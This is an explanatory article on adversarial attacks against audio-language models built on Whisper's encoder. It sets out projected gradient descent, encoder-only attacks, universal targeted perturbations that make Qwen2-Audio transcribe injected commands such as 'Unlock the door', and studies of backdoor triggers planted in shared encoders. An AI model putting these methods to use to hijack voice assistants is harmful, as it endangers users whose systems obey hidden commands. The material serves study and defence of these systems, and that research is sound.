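# Adversarial attacks on the Whisper encoders that audio-language models share

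## How audio-language models hear through a Whisper encoder

An audio-language model is a language model that receives sound through an audio encoder, a network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, and answers in text or speech. A user can ask it what the speaker in a recording wanted, or talk to it directly. Many developers build on the encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI published in 2022 with open weights, instead of training their own from scratch. An adversarial attack on an audio-language model adds a faint signal, called a perturbation, to a recording to change what the model does with it. Designing an effective perturbation usually takes detailed knowledge of the model. A public encoder gives an attacker part of that knowledge, even if the vendor keeps everything else secret. Much of the research on these attacks examines how well they work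 with knowledge of the encoder alone.

### From sound to 1,500 vectors

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which processes audio resampled to 16,000 samples per second. At that rate, a 30-second recording becomes a list of 480,000 numbers. By convention, each number lies between −1 and 1, the loudest values the format can hold.

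Whisper first converts the recording into a log-Mel spectrogram, using a fixed calculation that involves no learning. A window 25 milliseconds wide (400 samples) moves along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds (160 samples), and at each step the calculation takes the logarithm of the energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the Mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human listeners do. The resulting grid has 80 rows and 3,000 columns, since 480,000 samples divided by 160 is 3,000. A copy of Whisper's audio code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, defines both figures as constants. According to OpenAI's *Whisper* model card, a later version, large-v3, uses 128 bands instead of 80 but otherwise keeps the architecture of its predecessors.

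Two small convolution layers come next. Each combines three neighbouring columns at a time, and the second advances two columns per step, so 3,000 columns become 1,500 vectors. Over 30 seconds of audio, that is one vector every 20 milliseconds, which matches the native time resolution Radford and colleagues give for Whisper. Neighbouring vectors overlap because each draws on about 65 milliseconds of sound at this stage, as Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) calculate in *Stride-k Subsampling*.

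Whisper adds a signal that marks each vector's position, then passes the sequence through a stack of transformer blocks. In every block, each vector takes in information from the others through self-attention. The sequence keeps its length, but each vector can now depend on any moment of the recording, although Cho and colleagues cite evidence that Whisper's attention stays mostly local. The smallest Whisper has 4 encoder blocks and vectors of 384 numbers; the large one has 32 blocks and vectors of 1,280. The encoder's output is called the embedding, and for the large model, the embedding of the 30-second recording has 1,500 × 1,280 = 1.92 million numbers, four times as many as the recording had samples.

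### The missing decoder

The encoder is only half of Whisper. The other half, a decoder with the same width and number of blocks in the original models, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A Comparative Study of LLM-based ASR and Whisper* (2024) puts the division of labour in two lines:

$$H = \mathrm{AudioEncoder}(X), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{TextDecoder}(p,\ \hat{y}_{1:t-1},\ H)$$

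Here X is the spectrogram, H the embedding, and ŷ the text so far. The prompt p consists of special tokens that specify the language, the task and whether to print timestamps. The decoder attends to all 1,500 vectors for every token it produces. It can only transcribe speech, translate it into English, identify the language and detect when there is no speech, so it cannot answer questions about the recording.

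A language model already generates text, so developers of audio-language models keep Whisper's encoder and discard its decoder. The encoder and decoder are easy to separate. OpenAI itself cut the decoder of large-v3 from 32 layers to 4 to make *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, with what it describes as a minor loss of quality.

Running all of Whisper and giving the language model the transcript would discard nearly everything except the words, including what the model needs to answer a question like "does she sound annoyed?" The encoder's embeddings keep more of the sound. *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) found that they correlate strongly with background sound, even though Whisper's transcripts hold up well against it. The embeddings also carry speaking style. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier choosing among seven styles was right about 51% of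 the time at the first encoder layer of Whisper large-v2 and about 83% at the last, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

### The adapter

The embedding has too many vectors for a language model, and they have the wrong width. The adapter, a small network between the encoder and the language model, corrects both.

*Voxtral* (2025), the technical report on two open models from Mistral AI, describes the models' adapter in unusual detail. Voxtral's encoder, based on Whisper large-v3, produces 50 vectors per second, so half an hour of audio would fill 90,000 positions in the language model's input. The adapter reduces the rate by a factor of four, to 12.5 per second, which turns a 30-second recording into 375 vectors. Mistral's researchers also tried a factor of eight, but the error rate on French speech rose by more than a percentage point. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) describes a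 pooling layer that halves the sequence, so each vector represents about 40 milliseconds and a 30-second recording becomes 750 vectors. The model in *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) uses a single linear layer to expand each vector from 1,280 numbers to 4,096, the size its language model takes as input.

Adapters have few parameters. The one in the smaller of the two Voxtral models has 25 million, compared with 640 million in the encoder and 3.6 billion in the language decoder. Voxtral, like Whisper, pads recordings shorter than 30 seconds to the full 30 seconds. The Mistral team tried removing the padding but restored it after French transcription got slightly worse.

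The language model processes the adapter's output along with the text of the user's question, and has no other access to the recording. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) base their attack on this fact in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*. If two recordings produced the same embedding, no downstream language model could tell them apart, however carefully it had been trained to refuse bad requests.

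### How large a perturbation may be

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a recording x, and the model receives x + δ. Both x and δ are lists of numbers of the same length. Without a limit on δ, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could drown out the speaker and substitute another voice. Researchers mostly use one of two limits.

An amplitude cap keeps every sample of the perturbation δ between −ε and ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Ziv and colleagues set ε at 0.02, or 2% of full scale. The cap is the same however loud the speech is. A perturbation with an amplitude of 0.02 in every sample would be 14 decibels below speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, but only 8 decibels below speech with half that amplitude.

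The signal-to-noise ratio does take account of it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, define it as

$$\mathrm{SNR}(\delta, x) = 20\,(\log_{10}\lVert x\rVert_2 - \log_{10}\lVert \delta\rVert_2)$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the summed squares of all samples. Higher values mean a fainter perturbation. To get from decibels back to relative amplitude, divide by 20 and raise ten to minus the result. At 30 decibels that gives 10^(−1.5), or 0.032, so the perturbation has about 3.2% of the speech's amplitude and a thousandth of its power. At 16.3 decibels it has about 15% of the amplitude and 2.3% of the power. Published budgets span a wide range. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests speech recognisers at five levels from 17 to 37 decibels, which is to say from 14% of the speech's amplitude down to 1.4%, while *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) works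 at 20 decibels, or 10%. Two papers that both promise "small" perturbations may differ tenfold in what they permit.

Neither limit measures whether a person would hear the added noise. A loud sound masks a quieter one close to it in pitch and time, so noise of the same energy can be audible in a pause and inaudible under a vowel. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to its attack for any energy above an estimated masking threshold. Ziv and colleagues themselves cite work with human listeners in which signal-to-noise ratio matched people's judgements poorly, so the word "imperceptible" calls for some caution when no listening test supports it.

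### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks in this literature find δ by projected gradient descent, which resembles ordinary training except that it changes the input and keeps the model's weights fixed.

1. The attacker starts with a perturbation of zeros or tiny random values and adds it to the recording.
2. The model processes the sum, and the attacker computes a loss, a single number that falls as the output comes closer to what the attacker wants.
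3. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, yields the gradient. For each of the 480,000 samples it tells the attacker whether raising that sample slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much.
4. The attacker moves every sample a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. If a sample of δ has gone past the cap, the attacker sets it back to the cap. This is the projection. Under a limit on signal-to-noise ratio, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation instead.
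6. The process returns to the second step with the revised perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues write one round as

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

with α the step size and ∇ the gradient of the loss 𝓛. They run 500 rounds. Olivier and Raj use 200, which for the medium Whisper takes about two minutes per utterance on one data-centre graphics processor. A universal perturbation, a single δ meant to work on many different recordings, takes longer to find: Ziv and colleagues run 30,000 rounds, with an optimiser called Adam that adapts the step for each sample.

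The method is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the limit, because it goes downhill from wherever it starts. The damage it does is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible, and a failed run is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### What the attacker can reach

Step three needs a model through which the attacker can compute gradients, and published attacks differ a good deal in which model that is.

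An attacker with access to the whole model can trace the effect of each sample through to the words of the answer. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) assume this access in *SoundBreak*, where they attack models that take in audio and video using all the parameters and differentiating through every internal stage. Such access is rarely realistic for a commercial product. At the opposite extreme, the attacker has no access to any part of the target, including its parameters and gradients, and must optimise the attack on a surrogate model in the hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues work under this assumption, using several speech encoders as surrogates.

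With encoder-only access, which lies in between, the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but not through the adapter or the language model. This is realistic when a company downloads Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI offers under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and trains an adapter and a language model around it in private, because the attacker can download the identical file. Projected gradient descent then runs as before, except that the loss must be computed from the embedding instead of the answer. The attacker can, for instance, move the embedding towards that of a chosen sentence or away from that of the clean recording. The attack is also faster. Ziv and colleagues timed 1,000 rounds at 2 minutes 2 seconds through the encoder alone and 7 minutes 28 seconds through the full model, and the encoder-only attack used half the peak memory.

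The argument holds exactly only if the vendor left the encoder unchanged. If the vendor fine-tuned its copy privately, outsiders can't download the resulting encoder, and public Whisper becomes a surrogate for it, perhaps a very good one. Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, whose weights are public, without using the gradients of its language model. This is a fair simulation of an attacker who has no access to the language model, but it doesn't test whether such an attacker would have the right encoder.

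### Counting successes and errors

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated aim, which varies. Targeted attacks seek a particular output, and Ziv and colleagues generally count one as successful only if the model's transcription exactly matches the chosen command, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Hussain and colleagues study untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong output, and count only the questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and an attack makes it get 54 of those wrong, the attack success rate is 90%, although the attack changed the score on 54 of the 100 questions. An exact-match rate of 90% would be much harder to achieve.

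Word error rate, which suits transcription, is the number of words substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. Because there is no limit on insertions, the rate can exceed 100%. If the speaker says five words and the model prints twelve unrelated ones, the five substitutions and seven insertions give a rate of 240%. The measure also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text first lowered word error rates by up to half on several datasets, usually because of some quirk such as a stray space in a contraction. Comparisons between papers are safest when both standardise the text in the same way.

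### Random noise and optimised noise

Whisper deserves its reputation for robustness to background noise. Radford and colleagues added noise from a crowded pub to recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models. Several did better than Whisper when the noise was faint, but Whisper beat them all once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 10 decibels.

Olivier and Raj then compared random and optimised noise. They ran projected gradient descent on Whisper and, for comparison, on a transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English. The figures are word error rates on LibriSpeech recordings.

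| Model | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Optimised perturbation, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Optimised noise at 40 decibels, with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude, harms the large Whisper about as much as white noise at 0 decibels, which is as strong as the speech. The top two rows show that Whisper small copes far better than the SpeechBrain model with white noise but hardly better with optimised noise, so the huge and varied training set improved robustness mainly to white noise. The optimised attack was tested on only 75 utterances, and the attacker had gradients through all of Whisper, including the decoder. An attacker with access only to the encoder of an audio-language model has less information to work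 with.

Geometry helps explain the gap. A 30-second recording has 480,000 samples, so a perturbation can point in 480,000 independent directions. Random noise spreads its energy over all of them, and most barely affect the output. The gradient points in the direction that affects it most. If the loss were linear in the samples, a perturbation along the gradient would change it more than typical random noise of equal size by a factor on the order of the square root of 480,000, or nearly 700. Real networks are not linear, and the hundredfold difference in amplitude for Whisper large is smaller than that, but the reasoning suggests why training on noisy recordings offers so little protection.

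Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether a perturbation's shape matters more than its energy. Their perturbation raised the word error rate to 192.84% on HuBERT, a different speech encoder that they had included in the optimisation, compared with 9.83% for Gaussian noise of the same energy. When they shifted the perturbation in time relative to the speech, the rate was 13.92%, so most of the effect depended on how the perturbation lined up with the particular recording. Ziv and colleagues report a starker contrast, with 0% attack success for random noise and averages of 72.8% to 92.6% for their optimised perturbations under the same amplitude cap. Their control is less informative than it looks, because random noise could succeed only by producing one exact command by accident.

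## Which models reuse Whisper, and how much of it they keep

How closely the encoder inside an audio-language model matches public Whisper depends on which version the developer started with and what they did with it. Developers usually name the version in their technical reports. Many then trained the encoder further, turned its output into discrete tokens, or joined it to a second encoder. Since 2025, some have stopped using Whisper altogether.

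### Frozen and fine-tuned copies

SALMONN, from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, is the closest to ideal for an attacker. In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) froze both the encoder of Whisper large-v2 and the language model. They trained only the adapter and a small set of weights added to the language model, together about 33 million parameters, or 0.24% of the system. Anyone with large-v2 therefore has SALMONN's exact speech encoder. But SALMONN also has a second encoder, BEATs, for sounds other than speech. Both encoders produce 50 vectors per second, and the adapter receives each Whisper vector joined to the BEATs vector for the same moment. *video-SALMONN* (2024), a successor that also takes video, pairs the same two encoders.

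Alibaba's Qwen team initialized the encoder in Qwen-Audio (2023) from Whisper large-v2 and the one in Qwen2-Audio from large-v3. Both models' training objectives list the encoder's weights among the trainable parameters. The text of the Qwen2-Audio paper does not specify which of the three training stages updated them.

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the training in more detail but is inconsistent about the encoder's starting point, which is Qwen2-Audio's encoder in one passage and Whisper large-v3 in another. With the language model fixed, the team trained first the adapter and then the encoder. It then unfroze all parameters for a phase that included 300 billion tokens of audio data. The team also restricted the encoder's self-attention to two-second blocks, so the encoder would compute something different from Whisper even if every weight had stayed the same.

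Developers also take fine-tuned encoders from one another. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) used a CLAP-type encoder, which learns by matching sounds to captions. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) switched to Whisper's large-v3 encoder and trained it with an added decoder to caption audio, so that one network could represent speech, sounds and music. The resulting encoder is called AF-Whisper. *OmniVinci* (2025), which presents a model that handles images, video and sound, compared AF-Whisper with Qwen2-Audio's encoder inside that model and adopted AF-Whisper. With AF-Whisper, the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings was 2.1%, against 5.5% with Qwen2-Audio's encoder. Audex, the model in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), also uses AF-Whisper. AF-Whisper should therefore be a better surrogate than the original Whisper for attacks on OmniVinci or Audex.

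More such derivatives are likely. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) presents a fine-tuned Whisper encoder as a ready-made component for audio-language models and argues that fine-tuning takes a fraction of the resources needed to train an encoder from scratch.

Voxtral's encoder processes each 30-second chunk of a longer recording independently, so a perturbation in one chunk cannot affect the next through the encoder's self-attention.

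### Whisper as part of a tokeniser

A tokeniser replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed codebook, which lets a language model handle sound much as it handles words. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) builds its tokeniser by fine-tuning a pretrained speech recogniser. The tokeniser produces 12.5 tokens per second, and the paper compares its accuracy with that of Whisper large-v3, which produces 50 vectors per second. Kimi-Audio uses GLM-4-Voice's tokens and adds continuous features from a pretrained Whisper encoder because, according to the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025), these features retain acoustic detail that improves the model's perception.

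In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a Whisper encoder feeds the tokeniser directly. The system reduces the number of vectors by a factor of four and passes them to a residual quantiser with eight layers. The first layer picks the codebook entry nearest to each vector, and each later layer picks the entry nearest to what the previous layer left over.

Quantisation can remove the effect of a small perturbation, because the token changes only if the vector moves far enough to have a different nearest codebook entry. A stack of eight layers records finer differences than a single codebook, so it removes fewer perturbations. Kimi-Audio also gives the language model continuous features, which are not quantised.

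### Models that no longer use Whisper

Qwen3-Omni departs most clearly from Whisper. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that the Qwen team replaced Whisper's encoder with its own Audio Transformer (AuT), trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. AuT produces 12.5 vectors per second and has about as many parameters as the encoder of large-v3. The only thing it keeps from Whisper is large-v3's spectrogram settings.

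AuT is now a shared encoder too. The speech recogniser in the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) goes through the same first two training stages as Qwen3-Omni, whose weights are public under the Apache 2.0 licence, so attackers can download a version of AuT as well as Whisper. Qwen3.5-Omni, which the Qwen team offers through an API, uses a newer version of AuT. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), this version was trained from scratch on 40 million hours of audio and produces 6.25 vectors per second, half the rate of the public version.

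SALMONN's developers have also replaced Whisper. In *SALMONN-2*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced both Whisper and BEATs with SPEAR, a single encoder trained mostly on unlabelled audio. They report results comparable to or better than those of specialised supervised encoders.

The table lists the models by the date of the developers' report.

| Model | Date | Encoder it starts from | What the developers did with it |
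|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | October 2023 | Whisper large-v2 | Froze it and paired it with BEATs |
| Qwen-Audio | November 2023 | Whisper large-v2 | Made its weights trainable |
| video-SALMONN | June 2024 | Whisper large-v2 | Paired it with BEATs |
| Qwen2-Audio | July 2024 | Whisper large-v3 | Made its weights trainable |
| GLM-4-Voice | December 2024 | A pretrained speech recogniser | Fine-tuned it into a tokeniser |
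| Qwen2.5-Omni | March 2025 | Whisper large-v3, perhaps by way of Qwen2-Audio | Fine-tuned it and restricted attention to two-second blocks |
| Kimi-Audio | April 2025 | Whisper | Paired it with GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | July 2025 | Whisper large-v3 | Fine-tuned it on captions, producing AF-Whisper |
| Voxtral | July 2025 | Whisper large-v3 | Applied it to 30-second chunks separately |
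| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | None | Trained AuT from scratch |
| OmniVinci | October 2025 | AF-Whisper | Chose it over Qwen2-Audio's encoder |
| LongCat-Next | March 2026 | Whisper | Built a tokeniser on top of it |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | April 2026 | None | Trained a new AuT from scratch |
| Audex | July 2026 | AF-Whisper | Reused the fine-tuned encoder |
| SALMONN-2 | July 2026 | SPEAR | Used it in place of Whisper and BEATs |

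If the vendor of a closed model doesn't publish its architecture, outsiders don't know whether the model contains a Whisper encoder, which version it would be, how much further training it had, or how recordings are processed before they reach it. Testing the model with a perturbation made on Whisper would not settle these questions. The attack could fail because the encoder is unrelated to Whisper, because fine-tuning changed it, or because the service compressed the audio on arrival, and it could succeed even on an unrelated encoder, since perturbations sometimes transfer.

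Loose naming can mislead even when models are open. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) call Qwen2-Audio's encoder simply Whisper-large-v3. They computed their attacks through Qwen2-Audio itself, with full access to its weights, so their results don't show whether the public Whisper would have worked as a surrogate. They leave transfer to other architectures for future work.

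### What a frozen copy passes on

The public encoder is E, and the vendor's version is E′. The recording is x, the perturbation is δ, and t is a recording of the sentence the attacker wants the model to recognize. If the vendor froze the encoder, E′ is the same as E, so E′(x + δ) equals E(x + δ) apart from rounding. The attacker can then use the public encoder to measure how close E′(x + δ) is to E′(t).

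The guarantee covers only the output of that encoder. In SALMONN, half of the adapter's input comes from BEATs, and a perturbation that makes the Whisper half match the target may leave the BEATs half almost unchanged. An attacker could download BEATs too, but would then need one perturbation that works on both networks. SALMONN-2's adapter combines the output of every encoder layer, so two recordings that match at the last layer can still give the adapter different inputs if they differ at earlier layers.

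SALMONN uses Whisper large-v2, which has different weights from large-v3 and takes spectrograms with a different number of bands, so large-v3 is only a surrogate for SALMONN's encoder.

### Fine-tuned copies and the drift between encoders

If the vendor fine-tuned its encoder in private, the attacker can measure distances under E but not under E′. Define the drift at any input z as the change that fine-tuning made to its embedding, r(z) = E′(z) − E(z). Substituting E(z) + r(z) for E′(z) at both inputs gives

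$$E'(x+\delta) - E'(t) = \big[E(x+\delta) - E(t)\big] + r(x+\delta) - r(t)$$

and the triangle inequality turns this into a bound on the distance:

$$\lVert E'(x+\delta) - E'(t)\rVert \le \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(t)\rVert + \lVert r(x+\delta)\rVert + \lVert r(t)\rVert$$

Suppose the attack has brought the embeddings of the perturbed recording and the target within 2 units of each other under E, and fine-tuning moved the first by 3 units and the second by 1. Under E′, they are then at most 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 units apart.

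The true distance may be much smaller. If fine-tuning had shifted every embedding by the same vector, the two drifts would cancel in the first equation and the attack would lose nothing, however large the shift. An attacker who wants to push the embedding away from that of the clean recording gets a guarantee in the other direction:

$$\lVert E'(x+\delta) - E'(x)\rVert \ge \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x)\rVert - \lVert r(x+\delta)\rVert - \lVert r(x)\rVert$$

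This comparison requires embeddings of the same shape, so Whisper's 1,500 vectors have to go through the same pooling as Qwen2-Audio's before the subtraction. AuT wasn't initialized from Whisper's weights, so for AuT, r would only measure the difference between two unrelated networks.

A vendor might measure the drift on thousands of clean recordings and find it tiny. That would tell the vendor a good deal about r(t) and r(x), which concern ordinary speech, but not about r(x + δ). For a small perturbation,

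$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + (J' - J)\,\delta$$

where J and J′ are the Jacobians of the two encoders at x, the matrices that record how fast each number in the embedding changes with each audio sample. Two encoders can agree at x and still respond differently to a change in x. Ordinary speech explores only a small part of the 480,000 directions open to a perturbation, so fine-tuning can alter the encoder's response in the others with hardly any visible effect on clean recordings.

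The uncertainty is greater because attackers find δ by projected gradient descent, which searches for directions in which E is unusually sensitive. A different network is likely to be somewhat less sensitive in those directions. For example, a clean recording might be 10 units from the target under both encoders, with no drift at the recording or the target. If δ moves E's embedding all the way to the target but moves E′'s only 60% as far in the same direction, E′'s embedding stops 4 units short. The drift is then 4 units on the perturbed recording, up from zero on the clean one.

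On the other hand, E′ began with E's weights, and light fine-tuning may leave most of these sensitivities in place. The inequality doesn't determine which effect is larger, so finding out requires attacking actual fine-tuned copies.

Both encoders in OmniVinci's comparison descend from large-v3, yet the error rate with one was more than double that with the other. This hints that the drift can be substantial on ordinary audio. Some of the gap probably comes from the rest of the system, since the Qwen team reports a word error rate of 1.6% for Qwen2-Audio on clean LibriSpeech speech, compared with 5.5% for Qwen2-Audio's encoder in OmniVinci's test.

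### Same embedding, different answers

Two models with identical frozen encoders can still react differently to the same perturbation. If the perturbed recording matched the target's embedding exactly, both encoders would produce the same wrong embedding, but one model might carry out the spoken command while the other asked for confirmation or refused.

In practice the match is never exact, so the adapter matters too. SALMONN's adapter condenses each window of 17 vectors into one, which leaves 88 for a 30-second recording. Audex passes 750 vectors through a two-layer network. If a perturbation adds a vector d to one position of the embedding and subtracts it from the next, an adapter that averages the two positions removes d completely, while one that processes them separately passes it on. An attacker with access only to the encoder can't see which parts of the remaining error a given adapter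 will suppress or amplify. An attack that gets equally close to the target on two models could therefore succeed on one and fail on the other.

### Tampered weights

A shared encoder can also spread a backdoor. To create one, an attacker poisons part of the training data so that the model behaves normally until a recording contains a chosen sound, called the trigger. A developer who downloads the tampered encoder might install the backdoor along with it.

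In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned the parts of a small audio-language model separately. The model combines WavLM Large, a speech encoder unrelated to Whisper, with a three-layer convolutional adapter and TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. It transcribes speech and estimates the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, as loud as the speech. For the emotion task, they added the click to about 7.5% of the training recordings and relabelled those as angry. For transcription, they poisoned 5% of the recordings, replacing each transcript with a fixed malicious sentence and repeating the click throughout the recording because a single click had no effect.

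They first poisoned the whole system, then all but one part, then only one part while keeping the other two clean and frozen. Finally, they took one part from the fully poisoned system, froze it, and retrained the other two from scratch on clean data. This imitates a developer who unknowingly reuses a tampered component. The figures are attack success rates, the share of recordings with the trigger that produced the attacker's chosen output.

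| Parts exposed to poisoned data | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Adapter and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and adapter | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Adapter only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Reused encoder, rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
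| Reused adapter, rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Reused language model, rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Only the encoder could keep both backdoors almost fully working by itself. But when a poisoned encoder was reused in a newly trained system, the emotion backdoor worked only about two times in three, and the transcription backdoor disappeared, as did the gender and age backdoors that Fortier and colleagues tried. The 17% to 19% figures for the other two parts may include ordinary mistakes, since those systems identified the right emotion in only 53% to 69% of clean recordings.

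To find out where the backdoors disappeared, the researchers compared embeddings of the same recordings with and without the trigger. In the transcription attack, the average cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) fell to 0.62 at the poisoned encoder's output, but the adapter trained on clean data almost perfectly realigned the pairs. In the emotion attack, the adapter only brought similarity to 0.93, and enough of the signal survived to change the answer. The researchers hypothesize that clean training directly contradicts a false transcript, whereas the same voice can plausibly sound either afraid or angry, but they did not test this separately.

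It is unclear how well these results apply to Whisper. The researchers poisoned complete systems built on Whisper medium's encoder, with success rates from 90.1% for age to 99.4% for emotion, but they ran the component tests only with WavLM. They also kept the reused encoder frozen, while many of the developers in the first table trained theirs further, which may or may not weaken a backdoor.

Checking an encoder's embeddings for signs of poisoning proved unreliable too. A common defence sorts the training examples of the suspicious class into two clusters, on the assumption that one will be clean and the other poisoned. Here the clusters mostly separated men from women, because the encoder represented the speaker's gender more strongly than the trigger. With four clusters, the poisoned examples ended up together, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, knowing which examples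 they had poisoned.

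## Perturbations that imitate the embedding of a chosen sentence

If a perturbed recording has the same embedding as a spoken command, everything after the encoder works as though someone had spoken the command. In December 2025, Ziv and colleagues used this principle in what they call a universal targeted latent-space attack ("latent space" is another name for the space of embeddings). They made one perturbation for each command and added it, unchanged, to thousands of recordings they had not used to make it. Qwen2-Audio then transcribed the command instead of the actual speech in 61% to 98% of cases, depending on the command and the dataset.

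### Choosing a target

Two of the three researchers, Lapid and Sipper, had first tried the idea on images in *I See Dead People* (2023). They attacked a captioning model that joins an image encoder to GPT-2, using only the encoder's gradients. For each picture, they sought a perturbation that would bring its embedding close to that of a different picture, and the model often produced the other picture's caption. It did the same when they sent the perturbed pictures to a copy hosted on Hugging Face. Their main score measured only how poorly the new caption fitted the original picture, so it gives little indication of how often they got the caption they wanted. They also needed a new perturbation for every picture.

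An attacker usually starts with a written sentence, which has no obvious place among audio embeddings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, considered matching a recording's embedding to that of a written instruction, but rejected the approach because audio and text embeddings lie too far apart for it to work reliably. Ziv and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the command to synthetic speech and using the embedding of that recording as the target.

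*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes the same indirect method for images, in which a generator first makes a picture of the target caption. It also reports that matching the caption directly gave a higher similarity score on the surrogate models. Those surrogates were pairs of image and text encoders that produce comparable vectors. Whisper has no such text encoder, so a recording is the more natural target.

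A recording's embedding reflects the words, the voice, the pace and the moment at which each word begins, so a second voice reading the same command would produce a different embedding. Ziv and colleagues use one synthetic recording per command, so each of their perturbations imitates one voice speaking with one timing.

### The objective and the loss

Let t be the synthetic recording, E the encoder together with the spectrogram calculation, and D a collection of ordinary recordings. The attacker encodes t once, then looks for the single δ with the lowest average loss over D:

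$$\min_{\delta}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Averaging over recordings makes the perturbation universal. A δ that exploited a peculiarity of one recording would do badly on the others, so the average is low only if δ overrides almost anything a speaker might say.

The loss compares two embeddings A and B, each a sequence of N vectors, or frames:

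$$\mathcal{L}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{A_i\cdot B_i}{\lVert A_i\rVert_2\,\lVert B_i\rVert_2}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors at position i. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions), so each frame contributes between 0 and 2 before averaging.

A simpler choice would be to join all the frames into one long list and take a single cosine. Ziv and colleagues call their per-frame version stricter, and a small example shows why. Suppose the target's frames are (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the perturbed recording's are (10, 0) and (1, 0). The first frame matches perfectly and the second is at right angles to its target, so the per-frame loss is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The joined lists are (10, 0, 0, 1) and (10, 0, 1, 0). Their dot product is 100 and each has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99,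 and the loss is about 0.01. The single cosine is nearly perfect even though half of the sequence is wrong, because the larger values in the first frame dominate the calculation.

The per-frame loss is more lenient in one respect, because it ignores the length of each frame. If the perturbed recording's frames were (1, 0) and (0, 10), the per-frame loss would be zero, while the single cosine would be 20/101 and its loss 0.80. If all the frames within each embedding have the same length, the two losses are equal, because the single cosine is then the average of the per-frame cosines. Whisper's encoder ends with a normalisation step that tends to even out the lengths, so the choice of loss may matter less in practice than in this example. Ziv and colleagues do not report a run with the single cosine.

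An average can also hide where the errors are. A command that takes 1.5 seconds to say occupies about 75 of Whisper's 1,500 frames, and most of the rest represent silence. Ziv and colleagues don't say how many frames they compare. If they compare all 1,500, a perturbation that reproduced the silence perfectly but put all 75 command frames at right angles to their targets would have a loss of only 0.05. Much of the loss would then measure how well the perturbation erases the original speech. The perturbation does need to erase that speech, because a single leftover word would prevent the transcript from matching exactly.

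### Results on Qwen2-Audio

Ziv and colleagues optimised their perturbations on LibriSpeech's 100-hour clean training set, with an amplitude cap of 0.02. They attacked Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio. They tested each of three target sentences on 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets. MInDS-14 has telephone-style recordings of American, British and Australian English. LibriSpeech's "test-other" set has harder recordings than the training set. Speech Commands has one-second clips of single words. The table gives attack success rates, with unweighted averages in the last row.

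| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
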